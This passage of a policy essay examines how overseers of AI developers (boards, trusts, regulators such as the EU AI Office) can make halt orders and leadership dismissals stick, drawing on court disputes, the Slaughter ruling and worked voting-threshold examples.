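The department could remove Claude from its own computers because it controlled them. Its order that other companies boycott Anthropic lasted less than a month before a judge suspended it. Its original demand failed because Anthropic gave up a large customer instead of dropping the two restrictions. A government that can stop buying a product therefore may not be able to change how the developer behaves.

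The case doesn't settle whether a safety regulator could halt a model, because nobody ordered Anthropic to withhold anything from the public. The Washington judges also gave great weight to military needs in wartime, and they might trust a civilian agency less. But the legal lessons probably carry over. Two courts reached different results on much the same events, partly because one law required an adversary and the other did not. A regulator that wants its order to survive should have a statute that clearly covers the case, record its reasons in writing before issuing the order, and keep its officials from posting insults on social media.

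Anthropic does not seem to have been weakened much. By April the White House was discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, its new model. The government's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen since February, but Lin replied that the rise reflected the suspension she had ordered. Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the measures returned.

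The dispute also gives reason to doubt that a government will use its power to make AI safer. The government used a national security law against Anthropic for keeping restrictions that the company considered a safety measure.

### Who can dismiss the regulator

A president may be willing to fire an AI company's regulator. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, without giving a cause, according to the ABA Journal. The law allowed him to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A judge ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, but the Supreme Court put that order on hold while it considered the case, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* recounts.

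On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress create such agencies (Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026)). The president can now dismiss the heads of most independent regulators whenever he likes (DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026)).

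The Federal Reserve is the main exception. Trump tried to remove Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over alleged false statements on mortgage documents. She kept her seat because a judge blocked the dismissal while her lawsuit continued. The Supreme Court then upheld the Fed's independence the same day it decided Slaughter's case. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts named the Fed and the federal courts as examples of offices without executive power. An agency that ordered companies to withdraw AI models would almost certainly have executive power, so Congress could not protect its head in the same way.

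Weaker protections do not seem to achieve much either. Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies. A president may dismiss them, but must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email without doing so. Eight sued, and in September a judge found that he had broken the law. But she declined to reinstate them, because he could have given notice and dismissed them again a month later.

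*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) compared central banks' legal independence with inflation in 72 countries. In rich countries, stronger legal independence went with lower inflation. In developing countries, the law made no visible difference, but inflation was higher where governors lost their jobs more often. How often a government replaces its overseers may therefore be more informative than the statute, at least where governments ignore statutes. These correlations do not prove that independence lowers inflation, since countries that dislike inflation may also be more likely to protect their central banks, and high inflation can lead a government to remove the governor.

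*De Facto Independence after Delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) compared 16 regulatory agencies in Western Europe and found that formal independence from politicians was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice.

The Slaughter ruling gives AI developers a way around any future federal regulator, because a company that dislikes an order can ask the president to replace the person who gave it. The ruling could also strengthen an order the president supports, since everyone would know that the regulator was speaking for the White House. The regulator would be least dependable when a company the president favours broke the rules.

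State officials are harder for a president to control. Voters elect the attorneys general of California, New York, Illinois and Delaware, and no president can dismiss them. But Congress can override the state laws they enforce, as Anthropic's draft bill would have done in part.

The EU's AI Office is a department of the European Commission and is not legally independent of it. The European Parliament can remove commissioners only as a group, and only by a two-thirds vote, so a company has little chance of getting one dismissed. It has a better chance of persuading commissioners not to sign an order, because they also negotiate trade with the United States.

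## Design requirements for AI oversight bodies

A company that dislikes an order from Brussels can lobby the commissioners, and a chief executive who dislikes an order from the board can seek support from the staff. In both cases, somebody else can still undo the overseer's decision. Eight requirements would make that harder. Some draw on several real disputes and others rest mostly on reasoning about incentives, so they deserve different amounts of confidence.

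An overseer doesn't need to meet all eight requirements at once. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) looked at fifty older checks on power, including referees, bank supervision and quarantine, and found that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others.

### Control of money, computers and model weights

Allen Wu kept running Arm China after his dismissal because he held the company's seal, whereas the FDIC took over Silicon Valley Bank without a signature from its former managers. An AI developer's equivalents of the seal are signing authority over the bank account, administrator passwords, cloud accounts and the *model weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model.

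A board can arrange most of this beforehand. It can give the bank and the cloud providers a standing instruction to take orders from a named replacement once they receive a certified resolution. For the weights, it could adapt *escrow*. Companies that depend on a supplier's software often have a neutral firm keep a copy of the source code and release it if the supplier goes bankrupt. Dividing a key to the weights would be safer than keeping an outside copy, which would give thieves a second target. Five people, including the chief executive, might each hold one part of the key, with any three parts needed to publish or move the weights.

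Such control prevents sabotage, but it doesn't keep employees at work. At OpenAI, the directors lost a fight over staff, not over access to systems. A key also blocks only the actions that require it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that developers use their AI systems internally, sometimes long before releasing them, and might keep the best ones to themselves to automate their research. A halt order therefore has to state whether it covers internal use.

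The Arm China case is strong evidence that an overseer without this kind of control can be blocked for years, but there is much less evidence that having it is enough for an overseer to succeed.

### A successor or a safe default

When South Korea's assembly suspends a president, the constitution puts the prime minister in charge, so nobody has to find a replacement. The boards of OpenAI and the University of Virginia had to choose interim leaders, who stopped cooperating with them within days.

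A board could copy the Korean rule by agreeing each year on two or three executives who promise in writing to run the company for 90 days if the board asks. The promise should state that serving does not mean endorsing the dismissal, since an executive who disagrees with the board may still be willing to keep the company going.

The board should then test the plan. Large American banks must file "living wills", or plans for their orderly closure. American, British and European officials also rehearse the failure of a big international bank together. An AI developer's rehearsal might take an afternoon. A director would send the developer's bank a dummy resolution, the successor would try to log in, and the cloud provider would confirm whose instructions it would follow. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a power to stop something as "a claim, not a fact" until somebody has used it or tested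 it in front of an independent observer.

For a product release, the safe default is usually to keep the old model in service. Stock exchanges set their defaults in advance so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic. American exchanges, for example, normally stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent in a day.

If the board chooses a successor early, the incumbent may find out who it is and sideline them. Market Basket's directors also won in 2025 without naming a successor. But a company that depends on a few hundred researchers can't go months without a settled leader the way a supermarket chain can. The evidence for requiring an early choice is fairly good, though it comes from only a handful of disputes.

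### Promises to staff, investors and suppliers

Implementers have less reason to resist if they lose nothing by obeying. The FDIC and Market Basket's directors both immediately reassured employees about their pay. An AI developer could promise that a planned sale of employees' shares will go ahead regardless of who is chief executive. But the buyers would probably insist on a right to withdraw if the company were collapsing, which is when employees would most need the promise.

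Contracts with investors and cloud providers could require them to keep supplying the company, to follow the person the board certifies, and not to recruit its staff for 90 days. The contracts would also have to cover financial pressure, because a supplier that is also a lender and a shareholder could put pressure on a board without recruiting the company's staff. Zinner reports that seven companies bought Anthropic's shares privately alongside its public offering, and that five of them already sold it chips or computing capacity. One of the five, Broadcom, also offers to finance some of the rent Anthropic pays for its equipment.

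The law limits these promises. California voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and American competition law restricts agreements between companies not to hire each other's staff. A 90-day clause within a genuine partnership might survive, but a court could strike it down during the dispute.

Another reason not to bind staff too tightly is that a revolt can be a legitimate check on a mistaken board. Employees see the chief executive at work every day, while outside directors may see little more than presentations. Virginia's professors, for example, had a strong case against a dismissal that nobody had properly explained.

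But an open letter is a poor way to find out what employees think. Colleagues can see who has signed, and people sign for different reasons. Rosie Campbell, for example, signed because she feared ending up at Microsoft. A secret ballot three or four weeks into a suspension, once everyone has seen the main evidence, would be much more informative. If a large majority then wanted the leader back, the board should have to justify itself to a neutral arbitrator.

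The best promises therefore make it easy for people to stay while leaving them free to go. Both employers that made such promises kept operating, but each had other advantages. No known fight over an AI company has tested a supplier clause.

### Reasons that a neutral party can check

A board often can't publish everything it knows, because the evidence may identify witnesses or reveal trade secrets. It could instead show the evidence to a retired judge or an outside law firm before acting, and publish the reviewer's one-page opinion with the announcement. The opinion would confirm that the evidence exists, that it supports the stated reason, and that somebody has checked it with the people involved.

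Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a record that would help supply such a file. Before each important decision, the company would write down who provided the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still undo it. An independent supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would get a summary without the objectors' names, so a junior employee could object safely. With such a record, OpenAI's directors could have checked whether Altman had told the truth about a safety review, instead of relying on Murati's account.

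Courts have good reason to care about evidence, and emails from the Pentagon's own officials badly damaged its case against Anthropic. Colleagues are harder to predict, since Murati and Sutskever changed sides even though they knew the board's reasons. A neutral opinion would mainly have helped with outsiders such as Nadella. Checking also takes time and involves more people who might warn the incumbent. The case for this requirement is therefore good where a court will decide the dispute, but only moderate where the staff will.

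### Steps short of dismissal

In American mines, a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger can order the miners out at once, and the owner can contest the order afterwards. On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord to stop the line, and nobody may punish them for it. Both powers depend on a specific danger, not on anyone's opinion of the boss, so using them is much less drastic than dismissing a leader.

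Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a similar list for AI developers. An independent supervisor could stop a training run above a stated size, the release of a model above a stated level of capability, or the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. A concern would go to a named executive, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a deadline at each stage. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. This access would help evaluators find problems but would not let them stop anything.

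Most AI developers' written policies give even the board little role in overseeing risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on how far a board committee oversees risk. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver got 90 per cent because their boards can reverse or make the final decision. Anthropic got 25 per cent because it had no risk committee then, though it has one now. Nine of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen propose requiring AI start-ups to have a board committee on security and safety. A committee on paper is only a beginning, since these scores measure written policies and not whether anyone would obey them.

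Overseers can also use smaller steps as an excuse for never taking a large one. Swiss regulators had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of their powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Research on regulators who escalate gradually has found mixed results. The argument for smaller steps is stronger for quick halts, which need less cooperation than a dismissal, than for a long series of warnings.

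### Overseers who can lose and try again

South Korea's assembly could impeach Yoon a week after its first attempt failed because its members still had their seats. Protecting overseers in this way also makes it reasonable for them to act when success is less likely. In the earlier illustration, success was worth 10, failure meant a loss of 6 and waiting was worth 2, so an attempt at removal needed a 0.50 chance of success. If the overseer keeps office and can try again, the loss from failure might fall to 2, which would lower the chance needed to (2 + 2) / (10 + 2), or 0.33.

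Overseers need fixed terms, and money and staff that the incumbent can't take away. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, works through a trust. The trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2026) lets the trustees open bank accounts, hire help and sign contracts, but Meta provides the money and could eventually let it run out. To avoid this, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI developers pay into a common fund, so that none of them pays its own supervisor. They cite NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks any software that could endanger astronauts.

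An oversight body needs information as much as it needs money. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists access to the company's employees among the conditions that benefit OpenAI's foundation. If the safety committee can use that access freely, it doesn't have to rely on managers' summaries.

These protections could also keep bad overseers in place. Directors who have misjudged a case, or whom the staff no longer trust, could keep a company in turmoil by trying again every month. A pause of a few weeks after each failure, with an exception for new evidence, would be a sensible compromise. Cases as different as Market Basket and the FTC's challenges to hospital mergers support this requirement, probably more consistently than any of the other requirements. But successful second attempts make better stories than failed ones, so the known cases may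 make the requirement look better supported than it is.

### Rules that hold during a dispute

Premadasa expelled his opponents from parliament, Yeltsin dissolved the legislature that had tried to remove him, and Altman helped choose the directors who replaced his critics. A *freeze clause* would prevent such moves. Once the overseer gave formal notice of a dispute, nobody could issue new voting shares, amend the charter, remove an overseer or dismiss a witness for 60 days or until the dispute ended. The remaining overseers would fill any vacancy.

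Anthropic's arrangements fall well short of this. One of the four directors the trust chooses is a "designated" director, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. When the trust chooses that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the decision to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. If leaders and staff oppose the trust, the trust can be sure of choosing only three directors, one short of the majority it would need to dismiss her brother.

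OpenAI's foundation has somewhat better protection. The *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) guards the foundation's special shares against charter changes that would disproportionately harm its rights. But Altman sits on the foundation's board, which could change the safety committee's members.

A freeze could stop a developer from raising money it needs within those 60 days, and an overseer could paralyse the company by giving notice on flimsy grounds. The freeze should therefore allow ordinary business to continue and end early if an arbitrator finds no serious case. The evidence from presidents is strong, because those who retaliated against their overseers often won. The evidence from companies is thinner, although OpenAI fits the pattern.

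### Limits on the overseer

An overseer with all these protections could remove a good leader as easily as a bad one. Outsiders might also capture the overseer, and they have more reason to try when its power is easier to use. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that a government may use its power to get rid of safety restrictions, and an investor or a rival could try the same through friendly directors.

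Suspension is the best interim measure. The incumbent would keep their title and salary but could not sign, hire, fire or contact witnesses, and the suspension would lapse after 30 days unless an arbitrator confirmed it. The deadline would force the overseer to produce evidence and give staff and suppliers a date to wait for. However, the case of South Korea's acting president, Han Duck-soo, suggests that there can be something to gain from abusing even a short suspension.

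The arbitrator should ask whether the overseer acted honestly, within its powers and on real evidence, much as the Delaware court did in the Market Basket case. An arbitrator who asked whether the dismissal was wise would in effect become the overseer. Appeals also help the overseer, because employees are more likely to accept a decision that a neutral party has upheld. South Korea is good evidence for this, but its constitutional court had far more standing than any arbitrator a company hires.

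### Halting a model and dismissing a leader

A mistaken halt delays a product, but a mistaken dismissal may drive away the company's best people. The two powers therefore need different thresholds.

Suppose five overseers vote on each proposal, each of them independently judges it correctly 80 per cent of the time, and one proposal in ten is justified. Releasing a dangerous model costs 100 and delaying a safe one costs 2. Keeping a chief executive who should go costs 30, and so does dismissing one who should stay. All the numbers are invented. For halts, the average cost per proposal is

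0.1 × (chance of missing a dangerous model) × 100 + 0.9 × (chance of halting a safe one) × 2.

The formula for dismissals is the same with 30 in place of both costs.

| Votes needed | Justified proposals that pass | Unjustified proposals that pass | Average cost of halt rule | Average cost of dismissal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Nearly 100% | 67% | 1.2 | 18.2 |
| 2 of 5 | 99% | 26% | 0.5 | 7.1 |
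| 3 of 5 | 94% | 6% | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 0.7% | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.03% | 6.7 | 2.0 |

Two votes work best for a halt and four for a dismissal. Some organisations require only one objection for a halt. Before a rocket launch, for example, each station reports in turn, and any of them can stop the countdown with a "no-go".

Real overseers read the same reports and make the same mistakes, so the true error rates would be worse. The effect of capture also depends on the voting threshold. If two votes can halt a model, anyone who controls two overseers can block every release, while an incumbent with two friends on the board can't be dismissed if dismissal takes four votes. One answer is to let two overseers halt a release for 14 days and require three to extend the halt, so that a captured pair could delay a product but not stop it permanently.

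Directors also need legal protection when they order a halt that costs shareholders money. OpenAI's commercial directors have this protection because their duty is to put the mission first on safety questions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called this duty the most important concession in the settlement, although it judged the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Helen Toner had no such clear rule to cite in 2023, when a lawyer reportedly warned her about her own duties.

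### Founders and investors

Founders may refuse to build a company that others can take from them, and investors may refuse to fund one whose products an independent body can block. If so, strong oversight would push talent and money towards developers with weak oversight.

Anthropic's share sale is some evidence against this. According to Zinner, it raised nearly $120 billion before expenses although a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board, and the shares closed above their offer price the next day. But investors may have expected the trust never to act, and the founders kept a majority of the general vote. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring suggests that some limits do affect investment, since the company gave up its cap on investors' returns to offer them ordinary shares.

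Competition is the more serious worry. If only one developer halts a model, it may lose ground to its rivals, and their models may then pose the same risks anyway. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but would slow down only if the whole industry does. Governments could remove much of this disadvantage by giving every developer the same kind of overseer. A single company can still adopt protections that put it at little disadvantage until somebody uses them, such as a freeze clause or a succession list.

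### Rerunning the dismissal

Suppose the board of an AI developer dismisses its chief executive, and ten team leaders must publicly choose a side. All ten start out giving the board a 0.55 chance of winning, and each choice then moves that chance by 0.05, as in the earlier example of ten department heads. The three leaders most loyal to the chief executive speak first, and they would obey the board only if its chance were at least 0.70. Four others need at least 0.60, and the remaining three need at least 0.50.

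| Requirement added | Effect in this example | Leaders who obey the board |
|---|---|---|
| None | The board starts at 0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| Control of money, computers and weights | None, as nobody is contesting them | 0 of 10 |
| Successor | A respected insider accepts, and the board starts at 0.60 | 0 of 10 |
| Promises to staff and suppliers | Every leader's threshold falls by 0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| Checked reasons | The board starts at 0.65 | 10 of 10, even if a co-founder resigns first |

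The successor and the promises work only together. With the promises but no successor, the board's chance starts at 0.55, the first leader needs 0.60, and all ten refuse. With both, the board wins by the smallest possible margin. If a co-founder resigned just before the first leader spoke, the chance would fall to 0.55 and the board would lose all ten. With checked reasons as well, the board could withstand one such shock. The numbers are invented, and a slightly more loyal staff would reverse the result, but several modest improvements can realistically succeed together where each would fail alone.

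Control of the accounts would probably have changed nothing for OpenAI's board in November 2023. The dismissal would have had the best chance of holding with a willing insider, a protected share sale and a neutral Microsoft. Some staff would still have resisted, since the revolt began before Microsoft made any offer. If the reasons for the dismissal had been checked, Microsoft might have stayed neutral for a few days.

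If the directors had suspended Altman on full pay while a law firm examined Sutskever's memo, employees would have been reacting to an inquiry with an end date, not to a firing with a one-sentence explanation. That would probably have gone better than the dismissal did, even if Altman had used the time to rally support, as Demoulas's lieutenants tried to at Market Basket.

A freeze clause might have helped most, though indirectly. The directors had hurried because they feared losing their majority. With that threat gone for 60 days, they would have had time to find a successor, talk to Microsoft and check Murati's account. The clause would also have kept Altman from helping to choose his next overseers. Secure seats would not have saved the dismissal, and they would have kept three directors in place afterwards only if those directors had refused to resign while the staff threatened to leave.

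The outcome of an appeal could have depended on which question the arbitrator asked. Judging by WilmerHale's findings, an arbitrator who asked whether the directors had the right to dismiss Altman would probably have upheld the decision, while one who asked whether they were required to dismiss him would have reinstated him. If Altman had returned through an appeal, the board would have lost the case, but three of its members would have kept their seats.

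### Three overseers compared

The same requirements can serve as a rough test of the bodies that now oversee AI developers. "Unknown" means that the answer isn't clear from public documents.

| Requirement | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's foundation and safety committee | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works without the incumbent | Partly: replaces most of its directors, but can't order a halt | Partly: can order a halt; control of weights unknown | Partly: can fine a developer, but doesn't control the weights |
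| Successor or safe default | Unknown | Yes for a halt, where the old model stays; unknown for a dismissal | Partly: other models remain; help for dependent users unknown |
| Promises from implementers | Unknown | Unknown | Partly: European customers answer to their own regulators |
| Reasons a neutral party can check | Unknown | Partly: access to staff; no known arbitrator | Yes: can demand documents and test models, and courts review its orders |
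| Smaller steps | Unclear: may be able to block some decisions | Yes: can demand changes or halt a release | Yes: from information requests to a recall |
| Survives failure | Partly: trustees choose their successors; funding unknown | Partly: the foundation's board could change the committee | Yes, though it has few staff |
| Incumbent can't change the rules | No: founders and employees together can overrule it | Partly: Altman sits on the foundation's board | Mostly: developers can only lobby |
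| Limits on abuse | Unknown | Unknown | Yes: orders stand during an appeal unless a judge suspends them |

The AI Office does best, largely because it belongs to a government with courts. It is weak in the first row, which may matter most in an emergency, and its recalls cover only the European market.

OpenAI's safety committee is better equipped to stop a model than to deal with a chief executive who ignores the committee, because dealing with the chief executive would be up to the overlapping boards.

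Anthropic's trust has the most unknowns. Shortly before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, reported that the trust could block important decisions but that Anthropic had not disclosed the terms. Since the trust has no say over strategy or daily management, such a veto probably wouldn't cover model releases.

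These gaps are themselves a weakness, because an engineer or cloud provider who doesn't know the rules has no reason to expect others to follow them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer publish a map of who can stop what, who can override them and who must be told when they do. A company could do this on its own, without slowing its work or revealing anything about its models. The map would also show its staff, before any dispute, whose orders they would be expected to follow.
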